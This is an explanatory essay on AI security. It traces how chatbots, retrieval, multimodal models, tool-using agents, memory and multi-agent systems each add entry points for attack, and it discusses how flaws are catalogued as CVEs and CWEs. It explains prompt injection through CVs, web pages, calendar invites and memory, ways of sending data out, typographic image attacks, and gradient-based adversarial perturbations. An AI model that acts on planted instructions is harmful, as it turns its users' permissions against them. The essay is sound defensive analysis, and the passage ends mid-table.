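# How New AI Architectures Create New Kinds of Security Vulnerability, and How to Track Them

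## AI systems, their parts and how they are attacked

AI security deals with how outsiders can make an AI system work against the people who run it or rely on it. By the end of 2013, researchers had shown that they could make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. That program took in a picture and returned a label. An AI system in 2026 may search the web, read a mailbox, run code, keep notes for months and hand work to other AI systems, and each of these abilities gives more people a way to put material into the model's input. A system's architecture consists of its parts (the model, its inputs, its tools, its memory, the components it loads and the other systems it communicates with) and the connections between them.

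### One request through two systems

Suppose someone types: when is the city museum open on Saturday, and could you put a visit in my calendar?

In a text-only chatbot, the developer's software puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's question. It splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The user gets opening hours based on the training text, which may be out of date, and an apology that the chatbot can't help with the calendar. Only the developer and the user supply input to the model.

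An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It can use the same model, but the opening sequence is longer because it also holds descriptions of the available tools and notes from earlier sessions. The model's first output is a short structured request to fetch the museum's web page. Ordinary software outside the model fetches the page and adds its text to the sequence. The model runs again on the whole sequence and produces a call to the calendar tool, which the software executes with the user's permissions. The agent then stores a note, "prefers Saturday mornings", and writes its answer.

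The sequence now contains text from the museum's webmaster and from whoever wrote the tool descriptions. Anyone who can comment on the museum's page can add text to it too. If some of the page's text was saved in the stored note, that text will appear again next week, when the user asks about something unrelated.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a preprint that covers 116 papers, divides an agent into six parts: the model, a planning module, memory, the tool layer, the interface to other agents, and the runtime software that connects them. Chu also ranks the parties whose words reach the model by how much trust they warrant, from the developer, to the operator who deploys the agent, to the user, and finally to the environment, which means everything the agent fetches or reads. According to Chu, most agents implicitly give text from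 the environment far more trust than its rank warrants. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and traces attacks through tools back to it.

Chu is less worried about plain chatbots and holds that filters on their input and output cover the risk. That seems too optimistic, given how a model takes in text.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

Older technologies had a similar problem and mostly solved it. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. The fix, as the security blog Schneier on Security recounts in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), was to move the signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. In SQL injection, a comparable attack on databases, someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and a badly written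 site pastes the fragment into its own command and runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the typed text to the database engine separately, so that the engine never executes the text.

A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". The article's example is a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The developer meant the CV as data, but the model may follow the line as an instruction. Security people have called such attacks prompt injection since 2022. They call the CV version indirect because the attacker plants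 instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else.

Developers label the system prompt, the user's turn and the tool results, and they train models to give the developer's text priority. This makes attacks harder. But a label is usually just more tokens in the same sequence, and a model trained this way can still follow a planted instruction, though it is less likely to. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also concludes that labels and delimiters are useful engineering but not a hard boundary.

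It is less clear whether the gap is permanent. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reported insufficient separation in the models it covered, and conjectured that bigger models and more training data were unlikely to fix it. Those models are now old, and the test's designers acknowledged that it was somewhat unfair to them, because it used the user's turn as a stand-in for data although developers train models to obey users. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a change to the model itself. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of tokens marked as data, so the same word is represented differently depending on whether it is part of an instruction or part of the data. If such designs succeed, the missing boundary will be a feature of present models only. David C expects otherwise and thinks developers may never close off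 prompt injection as they closed off SQL injection.

The two positions are closer than they look. Rotation gives the network a clear signal about each word's role, but the network still has to learn how to use that signal, so rotation doesn't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does. Someone also has to mark the data correctly, which is easy for a fetched web page but harder for a suspicious email that a user pastes into a question.

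What an attacker gains depends on what the model is connected to. David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the established term for a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into using its powers. Once a system has tools, its designer should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. For the museum agent, that includes misusing the calendar and anything else the agent can access. David C quotes with approval a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The rule is appealingly simple, but if applied strictly, it would remove the agent's right to use the calendar as soon as it had read the museum's page, leaving it unable to do half of what the user asked.

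### The security vocabulary

Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary software security, and the recruiter's tool can illustrate a good part of it.

A *vulnerability* is one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. This is the core of the definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026; current version in effect from 25 August). The recruiter's tool has a vulnerability because the text of a CV can change how the tool scores it. An *exploit* is the input or procedure that takes advantage of the weakness, in this case the hidden line. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the *attack surface* in its glossary as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the recruiter's tool, it includes the text of every incoming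 CV.

A *CVE* is an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities. For instance, CVE-2024-3303 is a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. A *CWE* is an entry in a companion catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, which lists types of flaw. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. The type for prompt injection is MITRE's *CWE-1427*, published in November 2024. The vulnerability database GCVE lists the GitLab flaw under this type on its page *CWE-1427*.

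It can be hard to tell which CWE a prompt injection flaw belongs under. MITRE notes that indirect prompt injection may call for a CWE other than CWE-1427, since the root cause may be that the developer trusted a third-party source at all. A 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, allowed "AI command injection", according to its CVE record. GCVE (2025) lists it under CWE-74, a broad type for many kinds of injection flaw, so a search for CWE-1427 alone will miss it.

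MITRE's entry also rates proper cleaning of untrusted input as highly effective, which seems at odds with David C's pessimism. The entry's example partly explains the difference. A program asks for two catalogue numbers and puts them into a prompt. An attacker adds a request for a pirate-style poem after the second number, but the program can stop the attack by checking that each input has the form of a catalogue number. CVs and web pages have no such fixed form to check. Filtering them for known phrases does little to stop attacks, as David C points out, because an attacker can reword a planted instruction in endless ways.

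Not every weakness gets a CVE. The CVE Program forbids its cataloguers to accept or reject an entry solely because a product uses AI. It also advises them not to treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability unless something else is wrong, which on a plain reading could exclude many ways to bypass a prompt filter. Under its CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) does not assign CVEs to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules, and generally does not reserve them for flaws on its own servers. Microsoft, however, did file a CVE for Copilot, which it hosts itself. A product without CVEs may therefore be secure, or its supplier may file fewer of them.

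Definitions of an *incident* differ over how much harm an event must involve. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) includes alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm in *Name it to tame it* and calls an event that could have led to harm a "hazard". If a hidden line in one applicant's CV causes an honest applicant to lose an interview, that could count as an incident under either definition. If the recruiter spots the line in time, the database could still record it as near harm, while the OECD would call it a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and chose to include near misses.

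An incident also doesn't require an attacker. A chatbot that gives someone dangerous medical advice can cause an incident even if no security vulnerability in the sense above is involved. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an incident because somebody reports them first.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

Tracking new entry points should cover only attacks on AI systems that depend on the architecture of the system attacked. For example, a criminal might send a calendar invitation with planted text that makes the recipient's AI assistant forward private files. A criminal who asks a chatbot to write a convincing phishing email is using AI to attack a person, which falls outside this scope. Chu makes nearly the same distinction and leaves malware writing and automated phishing to a separate literature.

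Some incidents combine an attack on an AI system with misuse of that system. People often jailbreak a model to misuse it, and an attacker who has hijacked one company's agent can use it to attack another company. In both cases, it seems sensible to count the first step, which defeats the AI system, as an attack on AI and to treat the rest as its consequence.

### From image classifiers to groups of agents

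The dates below mark well-known public releases or milestones. Research prototypes often came years earlier. The stages overlap considerably, and several arrived in 2023.

| Architecture | Public milestone | New entry point |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a major recognition contest | The pixels of the picture |
| Text chatbots | November 2022, ChatGPT | Whatever the user types |
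| Retrieval: the system looks up documents before it answers | February 2023, Bing Chat | The documents and pages it finds |
| Multimodal models, which take in images, sound or video as well as text | September 2023, image input in ChatGPT | Signals or text inside an image or recording |
| Tool-using agents | March 2023, ChatGPT plugins; November 2024, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools | Tool descriptions and the results that tools return |
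| Agents with memory and skills (a skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads) | February 2024, memory in ChatGPT; October 2025, Anthropic's Agent Skills | Stored notes and installed packages |
| Groups of agents | 2023, Microsoft's AutoGen; April 2025, Google's Agent2Agent protocol | Messages from other agents |

Each row adds to the ones above it. An agent that accepts screenshots, loads skills and delegates work has nearly every entry point in the table, and an attacker can use one to reach another. Chu describes an agent that picks up a crafted document in a routine web search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and alters its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. Chu calls this one of three "production incidents" but describes only what such a document *can* do, so it is safer to read it as a scenario.

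### What a tracker has to do

Keeping up with these changes involves six tasks, which build on one another roughly in this order:

1. Compare a new architecture with its predecessors, part by part, to find out who can now write to the model and could not before.
2. Recognise whether a reported flaw fits a known vulnerability class, meaning a set of flaws with a shared root cause and a shared way to find and fix them, or needs a new one. LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, software flaws that an attacker can exploit only if a language model takes part, are a recent candidate.
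3. Watch for the attack in the wild, outside research and commissioned tests.
4. Count vulnerabilities and incidents under definitions that stay fixed from one year to the next, or at least note when they move.
5. Test newer systems against the attacks that worked on older ones, and also against attackers who adjust to the new defences.
6. Revise the classification when the evidence for an attack grows stronger, or when the next architecture adds a part for which the old scheme had no place.

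## Comparing architectures and recognising a new class

When a supplier releases a new version of an AI system, reviewers can find out what has become exposed by listing the same five things for both versions: what the system reads, what it can do, what it keeps, what it loads and which other agents it exchanges messages with. For each version, they mark every input that an outsider can write and every action that can do harm, then list the paths from the marked inputs to the marked actions. They should first check the paths that exist only in the new version.

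### Marking inputs and actions

The marking is easy to get wrong because the route by which an input arrives doesn't establish who wrote it. For instance, anyone who knows a user's address can send an invitation to the user's calendar. The list also has to cover everything the model receives, which may be more than a person would see. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies indirect prompt injections along nine dimensions, gives the example of a comment in a web page's HTML, the code from which a browser builds the page. The agent receives the comment even though the browser doesn't display it.

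Messages from other agents are also inputs, and so are loaded components, because a skill or a tool description is text that the model reads. Anything the system stores usually belongs on both lists.

Harmful actions are harder to spot. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several US universities and elsewhere, suggests looking at file access, command execution, network communication and updates to stored data. Two of the eleven real attacks it analyses used an action that looked harmless. Claude Code, a coding agent, asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown places, but it did not ask before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. `ping` first looks up the other computer's name, and an attacker could make the agent put a secret into that name, so that the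 lookup sent the secret out. In ChatGPT's Mac app, the action was displaying an image. The image's address contained the user's data, so fetching the image sent the data to the attacker's server.

### A mail assistant in four versions

The first version of a hypothetical mail assistant reads the text of incoming messages and answers the user's questions about them in plain text. It has one marked input, because anyone can send the user a message. It also has one marked action, because a false answer, such as a fake new telephone number for the bank, can mislead the user.

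| Version | Inputs that an outsider can write | Actions that can do harm | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Text only | Message text | Giving an answer | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 2. Adds images and attachments | Message text, images, attachments | Giving an answer | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| 3. Adds the web, the calendar and outgoing mail | The above, web pages, calendar invitations | Giving an answer, sending mail, creating events, opening web addresses | 5 × 4 = 20 |
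| 4. Adds memory | The above, stored notes | The above, storing a note | 6 × 5 = 30 |

Opening an address counts as an action because the address itself can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

The third version has 17 paths that the second lacked. Eight start at a new input, either a web page or an invitation. The other nine run from inputs the assistant was already reading (message text, images and attachments) to actions it couldn't take before. A team that tested only the new inputs would miss those nine.

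Memory adds ten more paths. Five lead from the existing inputs into memory, and four lead from memory to the existing actions. The last leads from memory to memory, when an old note causes the assistant to write another. No outsider can edit the notes directly, but one who can get text into a note through a message or a web page can in effect write to them. A complete attack through memory uses at least two of these paths, one to plant the note and one to exploit it.

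None of the four versions loads skills or communicates with other agents, so those parts of the list are empty. If the calendar functions came from a third-party MCP server, its tool descriptions would be a seventh input, and the fourth version would have 35 paths.

### Why the count doesn't measure risk

The number of paths doesn't measure risk, which depends on how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do. Having thirty paths therefore doesn't make the fourth version thirty times as risky as the first. An invitation that gets the assistant to create a bogus appointment is a nuisance, while a message that gets it to forward the user's mail to a stranger could be a disaster, yet each counts as one path. The fourth version might well be safer than the third if it asked the user to confirm every outgoing message and the third didn't.

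The count also depends on how finely one divides the inputs. Someone who lists PDFs, spreadsheets and text documents separately will count five inputs in the second version instead of three. Using the same divisions for both versions matters more than which divisions one chooses.

Single paths also leave out attacks that combine inputs. An attacker can place complementary pieces of an attack in several inputs, which the agent puts together while it works on the user's task. *The Devil is in the Context* calls this multi-payload injection. A filter that inspects each input separately may find nothing wrong with any of the pieces. The five inputs of the third version form 26 possible groups of two or more. Testing every group against every action is impractical, so it makes sense to start with inputs that the assistant normally reads together, such as a message and its attachment.

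It also helps to record how long each path can stay open. Chu sorts attacks into four groups: those that take effect within one run of the model, within one session, or across sessions, and those that sit deeper, such as a backdoor planted in the training data. A path can cross sessions even if the product has no feature called memory. For example, if the third version of the mail assistant reads back the events it creates, a planted event can influence it until someone deletes the event.

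### Three questions about a reported flaw

A new path needn't lead to a new kind of flaw. A tracker who opens a category for every flaw in an AI product will soon have a catalogue in which nobody can find anything, and one who never opens a category will miss flaws that need a different remedy. Three questions help to tell the cases apart. They are a working test and have no official standing:

1. Is the model's behaviour a necessary step in the exploit?
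2. Did the older architecture lack the entry point or the authority that the exploit uses?
3. Does the known fix fail?

If the flaw doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, it is an ordinary flaw in an AI product. If it does, but the older architecture had the same entry point and authority, the new architecture didn't create it. If the flaw passes both tests but the known fix works, it is a familiar flaw with a new route to it, and it can keep its existing CWE type with a note that a model is involved. If it passes both tests and the known fix fails, it is a candidate for its own class, because flaws in a class should share both a root cause and a way of fixing it.

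The known fix must mean the best established remedy for that type of flaw, which may not be the supplier's first patch. A flaw in Langroid, a toolkit for building applications on language models, shows why.

One of Langroid's agents answers questions about documents. When a question needs a calculation, the model writes an expression, and pandas, a widely used data library, evaluates it. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* that an attacker can get the model to write a malicious expression, which may let the attacker run commands on the host computer. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the flaw as code injection (CWE-94) and shows GitHub's severity score of 8.1 out of 10 (NVD, *CVE-2025-46725 Detail*).

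The first two questions are easy to answer. The exploit needs the model to write the expression, and a text-only chatbot could not get one evaluated. The third is harder, because Langroid's defences have a poor history. The fix for this flaw sanitised the input to stop "the most common attack vectors", in NVD's words, and added warnings to the documentation. Langroid's developers also put a filter on a related agent with a similar flaw. In February 2026 OSV's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026), an entry in the Open Source Vulnerabilities database, described a way around that filter and rated it 9.4 out of 10. In July GitLab's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) reported another incomplete defence in the same agent and in a second component, with a score of 10.

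This record does not support answering yes to the third question, because the causes were ordinary programming mistakes. OSV lists among them a check that returned a value when it should have stopped the program with an error, and GitLab cites a misunderstanding of what Python makes available by default. Anyone able to type the same expressions into the same evaluator would also have got through. Langroid's flaw is code injection by a new route. The established remedy for code injection is to keep untrusted text away from a full interpreter, for example by accepting only a short list of arithmetic operations, and nothing in these cases suggests that this would fail.

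A flaw in mcp-markdownify-server, an MCP server that supplies agents with documents in a simple text format, leads to the same conclusion, with one complication. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025), an attacker could craft a prompt that, once the agent's software read it, allowed arbitrary files to be read on the computer running the server. The entry lists a medium severity score of 6.9 and the type CWE-552, files accessible to outside parties.

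The answer to the first question depends partly on how the server is installed. In the recorded attack, the model is a necessary step because the attacker controls only a prompt and needs the model to call the tool, but anyone who could reach the tool directly wouldn't need a model. On the second question, a chatbot without tools couldn't open files. On the third, a tool restricted to one permitted folder can't open files outside it, whatever the model requests. That restriction wouldn't stop an attacker from tricking the model into revealing a file inside the folder, which is a prompt injection problem.

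CVE-2024-11394 fails at the first question. Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face, loads and runs AI models. It loaded one type of model file unsafely, so a malicious file could run code on the user's computer. The attack happens while the library is still loading the file, before the model has to produce any output. Programmers knew about unsafe file loading long before language models, and this type of flaw already has a number, CWE-502. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Trax Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2024) notes that the victim has to open a malicious file or visit a malicious page. Hugging Face rejected the report in October 2024, and the initiative published it the following month. OSV's *CVE-2024-11394* (2024) rates the flaw 8.8, higher than the original Langroid flaw, so an old type of flaw can still be serious.

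### Forty-one flaws that need a model

Ma and colleagues asked something close to the first question about a large set of published flaws. They define an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as a software vulnerability "triggered by the action of LLMs". This can happen in three ways. The model may generate something that another program executes, such as code or a database query. It may choose a tool or fill in the details of a tool call. Or other software may display or interpret the model's output in an unsafe way. They use the term LLM-ecosystem vulnerability for a flaw in language-model software that needs none of these, and their examples include the flaw in Transformers.

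The LiLCVE dataset covers 230 open-source components from Huntr, a platform that pays people who find flaws in AI software. A search for these components in three vulnerability databases produced 2,888 records after duplicates were merged. Five security researchers, each with more than three years of experience in vulnerability analysis, then reviewed the records by hand. For each one, they identified where the attacker's input entered, reconstructed how it reached the vulnerable operation and judged whether the flaw met the definition. All five labelled every record independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. If the evidence was insufficient, they kept the flaw out of the LLM-in-the-loop group.

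They found that 2,772 of the 2,888 records had nothing to do with language models. Of the other 116, 75 were LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities and 41 were LLM-in-the-loop, in five categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Flaws | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | Software executes code that the model wrote | 20 | Langroid |
| Generated queries | A database runs a query that the model wrote | 7 | LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data |
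| Agent or tool actions | The model chooses a privileged tool or its arguments | 7 | mcp-markdownify-server |
| Output rendering | An interface displays the model's output unsafely | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface |
| Output parsing or dispatch | Software misinterprets structured output, such as a tool call | 3 | vLLM, software for running models |

The categories are useful because each shows developers where to look for the flaw. CWE types help less with this. Four types for injection and command execution cover 65.9% of the 41 flaws, and they don't distinguish between text from a person and text from a model.

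LLM-in-the-loop flaws are a tiny proportion of the total. Someone who searched for the same 230 products by name and counted every result as an AI vulnerability would overstate this group about seventyfold, and yearly totals may be inflated in the same way. The proportion was even smaller in an earlier dataset, LLMSCBench, where Ma and colleagues counted only 11 vulnerabilities out of 1,229 that needed a language model. The difference between the two datasets isn't evidence of growth, because LLMSCBench covers far more components and goes back to 2008, when no products of this kind existed.

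Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) are rated critical, the highest severity, and one fewer would put the share below half. The selection may also push the figure up, because Huntr pays high bounties and people who hunt for money have a reason to concentrate on serious flaws. Huntr lists open-source software, so hosted products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot are missing. The records run only from 2023 to 2025, and the rule about insufficient evidence probably made the group smaller than it should be. The five categories are a good starting point for sorting flaws, but their sizes can't be used to estimate how common each kind is in AI products generally.

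The study also has evidence on whether known fixes work, although the researchers collected it for another purpose. They tested five automated repair tools, each with four models, on the flaws. The average success rate was 25.8% on the LLM-in-the-loop flaws and about 36.6% on the other 75. A successful patch had to block the attack without breaking normal functions, and many patches did only one of these.

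In the LlamaIndex case, the model wrote database queries, and an attacker could get it to write one that created files on the computer. A repair tool added a filter for dangerous keywords, but the filter also rejected harmless queries that contained a word such as "attach". LlamaIndex's own developers fixed the problem with an ordinary remedy, a permission check already built into the database. The check applies when the database runs the query, so it refuses the dangerous operation however the query is worded.

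However, these tests start halfway through the attack. Ma and colleagues fed each patched program a fixed set of malicious outputs and left open how an attacker would get a live model to produce them. They treat that as a separate, earlier problem, and people disagree about whether it is new.

### Whether prompt injection is a new class

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places prompt injection in an old family of flaws that come from mixing commands and data in one channel. In the 1990s attackers used overlong input to overwrite the parts of a computer's memory that controlled a program. In the following decade they used SQL injection and planted scripts in web pages that other people would open. According to the paper, attempts to recognise malicious input failed each time, and a change in structure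 succeeded. Defenders who recognise the resemblance can skip the years of filters and start with structural defences.

Other papers also trace prompt injection to older vulnerabilities. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) calls it a modern form of classical injection flaws. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) instead compares it to memory attacks, because a user's text can override the developer's instructions much as overlong input once overwrote a program's control data.

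A different ancestor is the confused deputy. In the original case, which Norm Hardy described in 1988, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file so that it could record its own use. Users could choose where it saved some of its output. One user named the billing file, which that user had no right to change, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had no way to specify that it was writing with the user's permissions rather than its own. One remedy is a capability, an unforgeable token that names a file and carries the right to use it. If the user must supply a capability for the output file, the compiler can save that output only where the user could have written.

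An agent that reads a stranger's email and then uses the mailbox owner's permissions closely resembles Hardy's compiler. *Silent Egress* (2026), which studies web content that makes agents leak data, accepts the comparison but notes that the classical deputy is confused about whom it serves. An agent may correctly identify the user as the one it serves and still be wrong about what the user wanted, because it can't reliably separate the user's request to open a page from the instructions on the page. Agents are also easier to attack. An attacker has to know the request format to trick an ordinary server into fetching an address, but can describe the desired result to an agent in plain language and leave the details to the model.

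*The case for a new class.* David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced security people to expect a complete fix. The older attacks caused data to be treated as instructions, but the computer handled the two differently, so engineers could restore the separation. A language model has no internal separation between data and instructions to restore.

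He also qualifies his own term for the model, calling it an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make an attack less likely and limit what it achieves. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use of the technology. His worry comes partly from the history of SQL injection. Attackers knew about it in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software before they understand this risk.

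The two camps disagree less than their labels suggest. Narisetty and colleagues concede that the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for natural language, which lacks the grammar that lets a program tell SQL commands from data. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Both therefore give up on a guarantee inside the model and put ordinary software around it.

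Their underlying disagreement is about how to define a class. If a common root cause is enough, prompt injection belongs with the older injection attacks. If the members of a class must also share a fix, its classification depends on whether the safeguards around the model count as the old fix applied in a new place.

There is some support for counting them. Narisetty and colleagues trace the new safeguards to ideas from the 1970s, above all the reference monitor, a small, trustworthy piece of software that checks every action against a policy before it takes effect. They tested one such system, Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. It reduced the average success rate of planted instructions from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote by hand to target Progent did no better. They call this a single small test with a weak model and say that a stronger attack remains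 untried.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* offers broader support. It explains eleven attacks on agents as breaches of five established security principles. All eleven breached the principle that sensitive information shouldn't flow to untrusted places, though I would give this less weight than the count alone would justify.

The principles are so broad that almost any breach would violate at least one, and identifying which one afterwards is easier than enforcing it in advance.

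The same paper explains why enforcement is hard. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can approve them at installation. An agent gets its task in everyday language, and the task may change along the way. It often has to follow instructions it finds while working, such as those in a tool description or a skill. Web browsers have a similar problem with scripts loaded from elsewhere, but they can manage it because they know which address a script came from and can restrict what it does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds that current agents, by contrast, can't easily establish where an instruction came from, and that the limits on its influence are at best probabilistic.

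The safeguards also protect less than a parameterised query does. In the mail assistant, a rule could stop all mail to unknown addresses, but a planted sentence could still distort the summary the user reads.

Prompt injection gets a clear yes on the first two questions and a qualified yes on the third. The exploit needs the model, and an ordinary mail program would have displayed the planted text without acting on it. The known fix fails inside the model and works only partly outside it. These answers seem enough to track prompt injection as its own class within the older family of injection flaws. The third answer could change if someone builds a model with a dependable boundary between instructions and data. Flaws later in the attack, such as Langroid's, can stay under their existing types.

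Some attacks fall just outside prompt injection even when it is treated as a separate class. In August 2026 Willison discussed an attack on Claude in which a safety classifier allowed a malware process to be created and then blocked the command meant to stop it. A reader objected that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison agreed and called it "more of a confused environment attack". Agent data injection, in which an attacker plants false facts instead of commands, is similarly hard to classify. A tracker who defines the class by a planted instruction will leave such cases out, so it is safer to record separately what the attacker planted and what the agent then did.

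## Attacks through images, sound and video

With a multimodal model, an attacker can plant an instruction in a picture, a recording or a video, where a text filter doesn't check. The simplest way is to put readable words in a picture, which can be done by hand with a pen. An attacker with a copy of the model can instead make unnoticeably small changes to the picture's colours until the model gives the answer the attacker wants. An attacker who knows how a product resizes pictures can hide words that appear only after resizing. These attacks require different skills and different fixes, so a tracker should record them separately.

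All of these attacks depend on how a picture enters the model. In the open models researchers have studied most, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a connecting network converts these into the same form as word embeddings. The language model receives the picture and the question as one sequence, so a picture poses the same problem as a web page or a CV.

### Words in a picture

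In early 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Training gives a picture and its description similar embeddings. To classify a picture, software compares its embedding with those of possible labels and picks the closest. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported that CLIP had, as a side effect, learned to read. The Decoder reported that when someone added a handwritten note reading "iPod" to a picture of an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

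OpenAI called this a typographic attack and traced it to units inside CLIP that respond to a concept in any form. One unit responded both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so adding a few dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP label it a piggy bank. Responding this broadly also lets CLIP recognise a sketch or statue of an object, so it would be hard to remove the weakness without losing that ability.

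Typographic attacks still work on models released since the first version of CLIP, including recent vision-language models. *SCAM* (2025) provides photographs with handwritten attack words, along with matching versions without the words and with computer-generated ones. The generated words had nearly the same effect as the handwritten ones, so researchers can avoid much of the work of writing words by hand. Vision-language models are especially likely to make these mistakes if their encoder is prone to them, but a larger language model behind the encoder reduces the problem.

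A larger model also reads text in pictures better, which may help an attacker plant a command there, since a model can't follow a command it can't read. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) first tried adding a written prompt to an image or a spoken one to a recording. This didn't work on LLaVA and PandaGPT, the two open models they attacked. Two years later, the security company Trail of Bits got several Google products to act on text inside images, as described in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). The systems in the two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

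Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen greatly widen this entry point. Such an agent takes a screenshot, the model decides where to click or what to type, and the agent takes another screenshot to see the result. Anything visible on the screen becomes input, including an advertisement, the subject line of an unopened email or the name of a file that a stranger has shared. An agent that reads a page's HTML receives hidden comments but not the words inside a photograph, while a screen-operating agent receives the words in the photograph but not the comments. A reviewer comparing the two should therefore remove some inputs from the list as well as add new ones.

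Text filters do little to stop attacks through images, sound and video. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) describes an attack that uses an image to deliver an instruction to a retrieval system and extract its stored documents. The paper points out that the usual defences, such as classifiers that look for instructions and filters that flag improbable text, don't examine the pixels of an accompanying image. A developer could run text recognition on every image and filter the result. That might catch a plainly written command, but it would miss an attack that uses a picture without words.

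### Changes too small to notice

An adversarial perturbation is a set of small changes to an ordinary picture that makes the model produce an output of the attacker's choice. The attacker has to solve this problem:

> maximise log p(y | x + δ, t) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

- **x** is the original picture, a long list of values for the amounts of red, green and blue at each point, scaled to run from 0 to 1.
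- **t** is the user's text.
- **y** is the target output, such as a sentence that sends the user to a malicious website.
- **p** is the probability that the model gives to y. It is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, each calculated as if the model had already produced the ones before it.
- **δ** is the list of changes, and **δᵢ** is the change to the value at position i.
- **ε** is the largest change allowed to any value.

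Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, an attacker can change a stored value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128.

The attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask, so the calculation adds up the results for many sample questions. In each round, the attacker runs the model and computes the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each value would affect the probability of y. The attacker then moves every value slightly in the direction that makes y more likely and cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the picture often works for questions that weren't in the sample. Computing the gradient this way requires the model's weights.

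Images suit this method well. A colour image of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 adjustable values, and a single computation shows which way to change each one to help the attack. Someone who attacks through text typically controls a suffix of only a few dozen tokens. A token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another, so the gradient only suggests which replacements might be worth trying.

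*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares image and text attacks on models including MiniGPT-4, which represents a 224 × 224 image as 32 tokens. About 10^362,507 images of that size are possible, compared with 10^128 texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Setting ε = 16/255 leaves at most 33 settings for each value, but still allows about 10^228,000 images. The gradient matters more than the number of possible images, because a huge space wouldn't help an attacker who had to search it blindly. In the paper's comparison, the text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and still did worse. Qi and colleagues caution that better methods for searching text may narrow the gap.

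### The experiments of 2023

The founding experiments appeared between June and September 2023. Besides the work of Qi and colleagues and of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they include the experiments in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) and *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023). All four groups attacked open models that are small and old by today's standards.

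| Experiment | Models | What the attacker wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
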